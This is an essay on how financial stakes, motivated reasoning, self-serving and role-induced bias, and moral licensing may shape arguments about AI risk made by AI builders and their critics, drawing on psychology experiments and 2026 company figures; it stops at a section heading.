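# How Self-Interest Shapes the Moral Arguments Technologists Make About AI Risk

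## What self-interest is, and why it is hard to see in an argument

People who found, fund, lead or work for organisations that develop advanced AI ("builders") take a large part in public debates about how dangerous AI is, whether AI systems could matter morally, and whether it would be bad for machines to replace humanity one day. Their shares, jobs and reputations depend on the answers. Psychologists have studied for decades how such interests bias judgment, and their findings apply just as much to the builders' critics, who also have salaries and reputations.

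Two statements from September 2026 show the difficulty. In an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years as irresponsible and unscientific, and put the chance at zero. Days later, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024 over safety concerns. Kokotajlo does not believe that companies can safely keep building stronger models with ever more computing power, and he said that the people involved "are doing something wrong".

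What the speaker stands to gain could easily explain each statement. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, and Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over the next five years. Nvidia would lose orders in a slowdown. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. If the danger is real, his resignation looks wise and his group's work looks urgent. Warnings from builders who stay in their jobs are no harder to explain away, since a company that calls its product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. Huang has made this kind of argument himself. He said of the AI leaders who warn of doom that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

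But the same two people also have interests that favor the opposite view. Huang would die in an extinction like everybody else, and Kokotajlo gave up a job at one of the leading companies in a booming industry. If a critic can find a self-interested explanation for whatever a person says, then finding one is very little evidence that the person is wrong.

### The kinds of stake, and how AI companies pay their people

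A stake is what a person gains or loses if people believe a claim. Money is the easiest kind to count. At the big AI companies, the largest sums come as equity (part-ownership), which can be worth much more than salary. Staff typically receive stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units, which turn into shares in instalments as long as the holder stays at the company.

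The best current figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the stock market in November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, and two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) valued it at $1.1 trillion in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The share price had hardly changed, so the two reporters presumably counted different shares. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of stock and kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion.

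The founders' salaries are small compared with their shareholdings. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gives the current salary of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, as $1.4 million each. A one per cent rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each of their holdings, more than 140 years of that salary. Some of their additional stock units pay out quarterly over several years, and only while they remain at the company.

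Ordinary employees also have a lot of money at stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates an average of $43.9 million per Anthropic employee by multiplying the shares behind all outstanding options and stock units by the offer price and dividing by about 5,300 workers. The typical employee almost certainly has less, because the calculation ignores what option holders must pay for their shares and early staff probably hold far more than recent recruits. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its staff depend on the company to arrange sales. It recently bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

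Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. If they keep the pledge, the private fortune at stake falls to around $4 billion each at November prices. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges have no legal force, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the share price limits how much the founders can give. The second point matters more for judging arguments, because a founder who sincerely means to give the money away still has a reason to want the company to prosper, and that reason feels like altruism.

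Other stakes have no price. Status is a person's standing with colleagues, journalists and governments, and for a forecaster of catastrophe or a champion of progress it rises and falls with the credibility of the message. Identity is a person's sense of who they are; someone who has spent fifteen years becoming an AI researcher will find it hard to conclude that the field should stop. Then there is a clear conscience. Kokotajlo, whom AI company staff have invited to speak about safety since he resigned, described to Mills a continuous internal discussion at the companies: "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" An employee who can answer yes to the second question gets to keep both the job and some peace of mind. (Kokotajlo is a critic, and people who invite a critic to speak are probably more troubled than their colleagues.)

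Critics and safety groups have the same kinds of stakes. A campaigner's salary may come from donors who think the danger is great. Mills also reports distrust of the independent groups that evaluate AI models, because some have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders.

A person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgment and they have an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. Bosten and Kleinberg take this definition from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). A founder who tells friends over dinner that AI is safe has a stake in the claim but no conflict of interest, while the same founder advising a parliamentary committee does have one, because the committee needs impartial advice. Someone can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, since the definition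 describes their position and not their conduct. Such conflicts are common. Of 58,687 papers on language technology published between 2000 and 2024, Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and by 2024 the share was above a third.

### Four explanations of a convenient belief

Suppose an engineer at an AI company says its models are safe enough to sell. The claim serves her interests. She may be lying. She may have reached the belief by motivated reasoning, weighing the evidence to reach the conclusion she wanted, usually without noticing. There may be a selection effect, where she believed it before she applied and people who thought the opposite never applied, failed the interview or quit. Or she may be right, and know it because she works with the models every day.

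Accusations of self-interest tend to confuse lying, motivated reasoning and selection effects, which call for different evidence. A lie may show up as a gap between what a technologist says in public and what she writes to colleagues or does with her own money. Motivated reasoning leaves no such gap, since she has persuaded herself first. Evidence of a selection effect would come from what she believed before she took the job. Whether she is right depends on the AI models, and checking that means examining her argument, preferably with the help of people who have no stake in it. Huang's phrase "ulterior reasons" sounds like a charge of insincerity. If the people he had in mind believe what they say, that charge is wrong, but they may still have talked themselves into it.

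The explanations can also be true together. A company may hire optimists who then reassure one another and turn out to be right. Proof of a motive therefore cannot prove a claim false, but it can weaken the claim as testimony. A listener who was taking the engineer's word now has less reason to, though any test results she produced are still as good as they were before.

### How people reason towards what they want

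The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews several decades of experiments and distinguishes two goals a person can have when considering a question. One is to reach an accurate answer, whatever it is. The other, which Kunda called a directional goal, is to reach a particular answer.

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules of inference that support the conclusion, and accept it if they find enough. If they don't, they accept the unwelcome answer, so people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They don't notice that their search is biased, or that with a different goal they would have remembered different facts and might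 have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from earlier researchers.

Experiments on self-image show that what people want to believe about themselves can shift what they do believe, but only within limits. Kunda and her colleagues led some students to think that extraversion helps people succeed and others to think that introversion does. Students came to see themselves as having more of the trait they had been led to value. Those led to value introversion were also quicker to recall times when they had been introverted, which suggests that wanting to have the trait affected how they searched their memories. But extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whatever the researchers had told them.

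A second set of results applies more directly to technical experts. Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Readers whose own habits made the findings threatening rated the study's methods as less sound than other readers did. They could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but they rated all of it somewhat lower. Careful readers can therefore be biased, and a long, well-informed, technically competent argument is not evidence that its author had no preferred conclusion. A desire to be accurate helps in some cases. People made fewer of several common errors when they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others.

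Kunda's review predates the discovery that many findings in social psychology do not hold up when other teams repeat the experiments. She also conceded that few of the studies had observed the biased search directly. Her broad claim, that people's wishes bias their reasoning within limits set by the evidence, is safer than any single experiment behind it.

### Why moral questions about AI leave so much room

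If evidence limits how far wishes can shape beliefs, wishes should have the most influence where evidence is thin and terms are vague. Kunda describes a study of this by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg. Most people rate themselves above average, and they do so more on vague traits such as sensitivity, which they can define in their own favor, than on traits with one clear meaning. This tendency weakened when the researchers supplied a specific definition.

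Like "sensitivity", many words in the AI debate have more than one reasonable meaning. "Safe" may mean safer than a rival's model, or safe enough that a government should allow it. Moral status is even harder to define. To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, so that others can wrong you. You can wrong a dog by kicking it, but not a parked car, though you may wrong the car's owner. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness or something else, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. So whether or not a person would like AI systems to have moral status, they can find an equally respectable theory that allows the answer they prefer.

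Successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, leaves even more room for preference, because it depends on what makes a future worth wanting, which no one can settle by measurement.

People who make claims about AI risk also lack quick feedback. An engineer who wants to believe that a program works can run it and find out within an hour that it doesn't. Huang's estimate of zero, which covered the period up to 2030, can't be fully tested for years. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can claim to have been reasonable whether or not it happens. Mistaken claims about moral status might never be corrected.

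This means that facts, which ordinarily keep wishful thinking in check, do so poorly on these questions for both builders and critics. It does not show that any particular builder reasons badly about them.

### What would show that a stake shaped a belief

A correlation between people's jobs and their beliefs cannot show that self-interest shaped those beliefs. Kunda discusses a 1965 study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but people who already thought smoking fairly harmless were also presumably more likely to smoke, and would have doubted the report anyway. Similarly, Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition science in which studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely to favour the product as studies without industry money. The money may have biased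 the conclusions, but companies may also have paid for studies of the products most likely to do well. If a survey showed that AI company staff worry less about AI risk than outsiders do, the cause could be self-interest, but it could also be that less worried people choose those jobs, or that the staff know more.

Kunda tried to avoid this problem in a study of her own, in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held similar views about caffeine beforehand, showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. This is much better evidence than the smoking study that people doubt claims that threaten them, although the women had still chosen for themselves how much caffeine to consume.

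One can also check whether a person's belief changes when their stake in it changes. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This holds the person constant, but it is still an imperfect test. People may change jobs because their views have already begun to change, and a new job brings new information as well as a new salary.

Public statements are even weaker evidence. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before the CBS interview, Huang had said AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of its systems without the world ending. Calls to slow AI down had grown louder in between, so one could argue that his view hardened as the threat to chip sales grew, but neither remark shows what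 he believed.

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of whether a stake changes people's beliefs. If chance decides who gets the stake, the groups should hold much the same beliefs to begin with, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the stake. Experimenters are not going to hand out Anthropic shares by lottery, but they can assign people a side in a dispute and see whether they come to believe in it. Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the lower group.

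## Experiments in which people assigned a side come to believe in it

People's views of fair pay can depend on which worker's role they are given. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one worker had supposedly worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Participants cast as the ten-hour worker thought, on average, that $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those cast as the seven-hour worker said $30.29. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what benefits oneself as fair or true. Later researchers gave people more detailed disputes to judge and found that the bias affects beliefs about facts as well as ideas of fairness.

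### A motorcycle accident in Texas

The best-known of these disputes comes from a real lawsuit. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues (1993) condensed the court file from a collision between a motorcycle and a car and gave it to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. They randomly assigned each student to play either the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, or the driver.

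Stark and Milyavsky (2019) later reused the file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* and described it as having plenty to support both sides. No witness saw the impact. The driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly, and his claim for pain and suffering looked high given the medical evidence.

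Before bargaining, each student privately guessed how much a judge, working from the same papers, had awarded the motorcyclist, and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the rules of a slightly later version. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's figure earned a dollar. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

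Students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher than students playing the driver did, and considered a settlement $17,709 higher to be fair. Those are large gaps for a case worth about $30,000. Both sides had read the same pages and were guessing the same number, so the gaps show bias whatever the right answer was. Each side remembered more of the arguments that helped it and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. Partners who were further apart haggled longer and failed to settle more often.

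That last result was only a correlation, and stubborn people might both claim more and concede less. So Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when people learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the file. Others read it and wrote down both answers before learning their roles. Learning the role first widened the average gap between partners by about $26,000 on the fair settlement and $25,500 on the judge's award, and more of those pairs failed to reach a deal. Most of the bias therefore entered while people were reading. Autor gives the researchers' explanation that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterward.

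Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the case again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original claim with the claim of no effect shifted most of the credence to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, because the results pointed the same way and the bias in how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. A reader could reasonably judge the settlement result less favorably. The evidence that roles shift beliefs replicated better, with effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.39 on the two measures of bias, compared with 1.09 and 0.93 in the original.

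Even the size of the 1993 result is uncertain, and calling it anything from moderate to large is defensible. Stark and Milyavsky calculate it as 0.42 for predictions of the award and 0.53 for fairness, while a later review of the field gives 0.83 and 1.09 for the same two gaps. The two teams presumably derived the standard deviation from the published figures in different ways.

Taking a side biases people's ideas of fairness more than their predictions. Stark and Milyavsky gave the accident file, with the sums raised by half for inflation, to 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side or the other. They also reworded the second question to ask what settlement the students themselves would consider fair, whatever the judge had decided. Among students who received no help in correcting their bias, the two sides' answers differed by $8,172 on the judge's award, which could be chance, and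 by $16,351 on the fair settlement, which almost certainly was not. The judge determines whether a prediction of the award is correct, but nobody can look up a fair settlement.

More information does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that giving negotiators in a simulated wage dispute more background made their judgments of fairness more self-serving, presumably because they had more facts to choose from. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same bias when researchers asked each side which other school districts it considered comparable. The negotiators might have named favorable districts as a tactic, as Autor warns, and their roles were not randomly assigned. A builder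 who calls her company careful can likewise choose which rival to compare it with.

### Debaters who argue for sport

Students pretending to be motorists have little practice at arguing and little reason to care. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, therefore surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. At these events, the organizers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. The debaters know that the assignment is random, so they can't take their side as a hint about which case is stronger.

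The researchers questioned debaters just before they spoke and again after the hour-long debate. They asked how likely certain factual statements were to be true, choosing statements that would help one side if true. To measure confidence in the case rather than in one's own speaking, they asked how likely the side in favor was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. They also had debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. Accurate answers about the facts and the other rooms improved a debater's chance of a cash prize, so pretending to believe in one's side would have reduced that chance.

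Before the debaters knew the motions, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts (an effect size of 0.26) and 6 points apart on which side would win in other debates (0.23), with each group leaning towards its own side. Donations hardly differed (0.05), and before the debate the difference could have been chance. On the facts, the gap between left-wing and right-wing debaters was under 5 points, smaller than the gap between assigned sides, though few of these debaters were far to the right.

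After an hour of debating skilled opponents, the two sides were about as far apart as before. The gap in factual beliefs fell from 7 points to 5 and the gap in confidence rose from 6 to 8, but both changes were too small to distinguish from chance. A small difference in donations appeared. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since they could name more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained.

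In the two online competitions, the researchers also offered a prize of either €5 or €50 for an accurate answer. The larger prize made no detectable difference to factual beliefs. It roughly halved the gap in confidence, from 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Despite the tenfold increase, this was a weak test, because debaters still had little money to gain by correcting their bias. Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters with the competitions' judges, who had no side, and calculated that the bias lowered a debater's expected winnings by about 19 cents with the small prize and €2 with the large one.

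Debaters with more than the typical number of years of experience showed about half the bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The judges, most of whom knew debating well, predicted the bias and even overestimated it for factual beliefs, so people can go on talking themselves into things even when their community knows they do it. Believing in their assigned side may also help debaters, since those whose beliefs happened to fit it scored slightly higher, although the evidence for this is weak.

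The effects at these competitions averaged about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this is because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers may choose disputes that leave a lot of room for bias. The effect on factual beliefs did vary by topic. It was more than three times the average on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, and absent on some other motions.

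### Paid advice and convenient ignorance

The accident case and the debates assign people a side to argue. Other experimenters have paid people to give particular advice, which is closer to the position of someone whose shares rise when more people believe a claim. In *Bribing the self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues had 900 online workers advise a client on which of two investments to choose, with a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers learned about the commission before they reviewed the investments, and others learned afterwards. Those who learned first were about 34 percentage points more likely to think that the client would prefer the investment that earned them a commission, according to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. The order mattered, as in the accident case, because people who have already formed an honest opinion find it harder to convince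 themselves that they hold a different one.

Gneezy's advisers earned nothing for stating their beliefs accurately, so some may have been defending their advice rather than reporting what they thought. Chen and Gesche (2017) tested this better in *Persistent bias in advice-giving* by letting advisers choose an investment for themselves. Advisers who had received a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it with their own money. That estimate is rough because the study had only 99 participants, but there is similar evidence from finance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers privately hold the underperforming funds they earn commissions on, and that people who worked in the sales departments of mortgage firms before the 2008 crash did worse with their own property investments than non-specialists.

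This limits what we can learn from how a technologist invests her own money. If she keeps her whole fortune in her company's shares, she has shown only that she believes in the company, as the mortgage sellers believed in housing.

People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered players a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three-quarters took the equal split. In another version, players still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but did not know whether taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1 or $5. They could find out for free with one click, but nearly half did not. When taking $6 did leave the stranger with only $1, fewer than four in ten players chose $5 instead.

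The original groups were small, but many laboratories have since run versions of the game. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled experiments with more than 6,000 people and found that about 40% avoided the information, and that the chance to stay ignorant cut generous choices by roughly 16 percentage points. Some of those who did not click were probably just inattentive. A company can similarly avoid information by not commissioning a test whose result might oblige it to delay a product, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was avoiding the result or was just too busy to run the test.

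### Arguing can bias people who have nothing to gain

Self-interest may not explain all of these results, since being assigned a side may be enough to change what people believe. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports an experiment in which 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. They worked in groups of three, with one student speaking for the government, one speaking for the defendant and one playing a judge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, about 50% of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had spoken for the defendant and 40% of those who had played judges.

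By then the exercise was over and the students had nothing to win by favoring their old side. Spamann therefore avoids the term "motivated reasoning" and calls the effect "role-induced bias". An alternative explanation is that people who build one case can think of more arguments for it, and fail to allow for that when they judge. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* similarly suggests that points auditors make in one role come to mind more easily in the next. The debaters' results partly support this explanation. They had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explained 14% of the bias in factual beliefs and 44% of the bias in confidence.

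If this explanation is even partly right, selling one's shares would not eliminate the bias. A company spokesperson on a flat salary who spends every working day explaining why the product is safe would still become more inclined to believe it, as would a campaigner who spends every day arguing that the product is unsafe.

The averages also don't show how much people differ. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias. Stark and Milyavsky found that students with a strong dislike of ambiguity, measured by a 42-item questionnaire, took their own side's view considerably more than other students did. We could therefore infer little about a particular builder from a result about builders as a group.

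### Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case

The obvious remedies for this bias mostly fail. Spamann showed half of his later students a message reminding them that they had been advocates and asking for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". It had no detectable effect, although his sample was too small to exclude a modest benefit. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective but still leaned towards the side they worked for. Engel and Glockner themselves offered €100 for accurate predictions of a court's ruling, and Stark and Milyavsky report that this also failed.

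Babcock and colleagues found that warning disputants about the bias did no better, changing neither the bias nor the number of settlements. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. People in the AI debate who accuse the other camp of ulterior motives may well be right about that camp and still overlook their own bias.

Having people list the weaknesses in their own case did bring the two sides closer together. In 1997 Babcock and colleagues ran the accident case with 98 business students and asked half of them, after reading the file, to think carefully about these weaknesses and write them down. Pairs who did this differed by an average of $4,676 in their predictions of the award, compared with $21,783 for the other pairs. Only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and their average legal costs were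 half as high.

These results are impressive, but they come from only 49 pairs. The instructions that asked for a list also included a statement that people in a dispute are often surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected, and some students may have lowered their estimates because of it.

Stark and Milyavsky tested the exercise on their much larger group, with slightly less suggestive wording. It eliminated the difference between the two sides' predictions of what a judge would do, but barely changed their disagreement about a fair settlement. That gap was $15,684 with the exercise and $16,351 without it. The students had taken the task seriously, and most listed more than one sensible weakness in their case. They could recognize these weaknesses and adjust their predictions while still thinking that their client deserved the money.

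Stark and Milyavsky also report that the exercise failed when other researchers tried it on practicing lawyers forecasting the results of their own cases. Those researchers suggested that lawyers who are more invested in the outcome may resist correction. Stark and Milyavsky think that making people describe the dispute as the other side sees it might work better for judgments of fairness. This has reduced bias in studies of fair pay and shared resources, but they did not test it on the accident case.

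For an AI company, the exercise would mean asking the people who want to release a model to write the best case against releasing it. On this evidence, that could improve their forecast of what the model will do, but there is much less reason to expect it to change their view of whether the company is entitled to take the risk.

### From students to builders

Three features of the experiments are also present, and stronger, in the AI debate. The accident file was ambiguous, and questions about catastrophic risk or the moral status of machines are even more ambiguous. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare a case, while founders and campaigners argue theirs for years to investors, recruits, journalists and governments. Participants seem to have believed what they said, since they gave their answers in private and often stood to lose money by being wrong, and builders who have persuaded themselves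 will be sincere too.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the evidence is mixed on whether professionals are less biased. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts, but *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) reports that in a legal setting, the only people who were too optimistic about the result were those playing roles in which they had long experience.

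The stakes were also small, usually a few dollars or part of a course grade, while an employee of a leading AI company may hold shares worth millions. No experiment has tested stakes near that size, so it is unknown whether the bias grows in proportion. Larger stakes also increase the incentive to be right, since a company that wrongly believes its model is reliable will lose customers. It is less clear that anyone at the company faces personal consequences for being wrong about a catastrophe that is decades away or never comes.

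The longest follow-up at the debating competitions was a day. Over years, advocacy might deepen a belief, or working with the models might correct it. Unlike the debaters, builders chose their side, and many had opinions about AI before they had any stake in it. The 1995 experiment gives some reason to think that an opinion formed before a person has a stake is more robust.

The largest gap between these experiments and arguments about AI risk is in subject matter. A judge's award is a number, and the factual statements put to the debaters had answers that the researchers could check. The fair settlement and the donations to charity came closest to moral questions. The bias was most persistent in the first and barely detectable in the second. This may be because people can easily change their opinion about what is fair in a stranger's accident, while a charity's cause may touch on values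 they held long before the experiment. If so, a stake in AI might easily shift a builder's view of how much risk is acceptable but have much less effect on her view of whether humanity should survive.

The debaters' two sides ended up only 7 points apart on the facts, with the neutral judges' answers in between, so each side had moved just a few points from where it would otherwise have been. A bias of that size could tip a close decision about whether to release a model, but it could not, on its own, make someone who would otherwise see a serious danger see none.

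## Experiments on whether good deeds license worse ones

Someone who has just done a good deed may feel freer to do something worse, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Builders and their critics can both point to good deeds, such as safety commitments, donations and resignations on principle, so if the effect is real, it could change how strictly either side judges its own conduct. Unlike the bias in the accident case, which comes from having a stake in the conclusion, moral licensing would remove a reason to hold back.

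Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms by which good deeds might license bad ones, moral credits and moral credentials. Moral credits work like a bank balance that good deeds add to and bad deeds draw down. The bad deed still looks bad, but the person feels that her earlier good deeds make up for it. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares credits to carbon offsets, which compensate for pollution without making it any less harmful. A moral credential changes how the later act looks. If a manager has often promoted women, her decision to hire a man looks like a judgment about two candidates rather than sexism, and she may never think that she did anything wrong.

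In theory, moral credentials should work best when the later act is ambiguous and in the same field as the good deed. A record of fairness to women, for example, would not help someone accused of theft. Moral credits should excuse many kinds of misdeeds until they are used up, though most theorists now make an exception for blatant hypocrisy.

### The hiring experiment

The experiment that made licensing famous tested moral credentials. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) asked 132 Princeton students to make two decisions about jobs. The students first chose one of five applicants for a starting position at a consulting firm. One applicant was plainly the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a white woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a white man for a control group.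 The other four applicants were always white men. About 83% of the students picked the best applicant, so most of those outside the control group had just hired a woman or a Black man.

After a few filler questions, some students imagined running a cement company that needed a representative to visit building sites and bargain with contractors. Others imagined being the police chief of an all-white rural town, where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year. The first group then rated whether the job was better suited to a man or a woman, and the second whether it was better suited to a white or a Black officer. Both used a seven-point scale on which 4 meant no preference. Monin and Miller wrote both stories so that students would have a respectable-sounding reason to favor the man or the white officer.

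Students given the chance to hire a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8 on this scale, compared with 4.4 in the control group. Xiao and colleagues calculate an effect size of 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.79, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to large.

Choosing the best applicant was weak evidence of a student's views, because turning that applicant down would have been foolish whatever the student thought of women or Black people. Yet the students behaved as if they had proved they weren't prejudiced. Monin and Miller thought the choice made students less afraid of seeming prejudiced, and so more willing to say what they already thought, without making anyone more prejudiced. If they are right, people with moral credentials may say more objectionable things and also be more candid.

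### How the estimates shrank

Monin and Miller also ran a version in which students could reject blatantly sexist statements before answering the question about the cement company. The effect was very large among men (0.87), but women showed none. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, reports that many laboratories jointly repeated this version with 3,286 people and found an effect of about 0.15.

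Estimates for the whole literature have also fallen. The first meta-analysis, in 2015, combined 91 studies with a total of 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 people each, but an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Studies this small would usually miss it, so a literature full of positive results suggests that many studies that failed to detect an effect were never published.

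Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two corrections for this bias. The first, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies reach statistical significance only when they find large effects. If journals prefer significant results, small published studies will show bigger effects than large ones, and an analyst can extend that trend to estimate what an enormous study would find. This gave *d* = −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The second, a selection model, estimates how much less often non-significant results get into the data and calculates what the average would be if none were missing, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott warn that −0.05 may be too low and 0.18 too high, which leaves a small effect or none.

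Earlier syntheses had also left out studies whose authors had not predicted licensing. In 2024 Ferguson and colleagues included them and analyzed 217 results from 31,242 people. The average effect was close to zero. Licensing appeared reliably only when the later behavior was actively bad, such as cheating or discriminating, where the effect was *g* = 0.25. Studies that measured whether people did less good, for instance by giving less to charity, found no licensing on average. The 0.25 effect fell to roughly zero under the same two corrections that Kuper and Bott had used.

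These data gave little support to either theory. In the conditions that should favor credentials, people behaved either slightly better than the control groups or no differently, depending on how Ferguson and colleagues classified ambiguous acts. The conditions that should favor credits showed no effect. Ferguson and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people recall their good deeds as an excuse when tempted. Licensing would then be a form of motivated reasoning, though a more conscious one than Kunda described. This could explain why licensing appeared for behavior that brings a gain, such as cheating, but Ferguson and colleagues call the idea speculative.

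### Repeating the experiments

Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result cannot stop publication. They recruited online and analyzed answers from 932 adults in the United States, about two-thirds of them in conditions copied from the 2001 experiment. The effect was close to zero (0.08) in the police scenario and −0.38 in the cement scenario, where people who had had the chance to hire the woman were less likely than the control group to say that the job suited a man. Excluding everyone who had not chosen the star applicant changed these figures to 0.03 and −0.50.

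The control groups in 2024 leaned further towards men and white officers than the Princeton students had, which counts against the idea that Americans are now too unprejudiced for the experiment to work. A reviewer suggested to Xiao and colleagues that choosing a woman may now remind people of arguments about positive discrimination and lead them to insist that gender should not matter. If so, the choice may no longer work as a credential. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this.

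A single failed replication could reflect a problem with one method, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, picked licensing experiments at random from the literature and repeated them with two and a half times as many participants. Random selection matters because researchers who choose which experiments to repeat may choose results they already doubt. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only two of the 25 new ones, and one of those two was marginal. Five of the new findings showed the opposite effect, and 18 showed no clear effect.

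This is the strongest evidence against licensing as a general tendency. But Donnelly and colleagues ran every experiment online, which excluded any that wouldn't work there, so they may have missed an effect that depends on other people being present.

### Whether an audience matters

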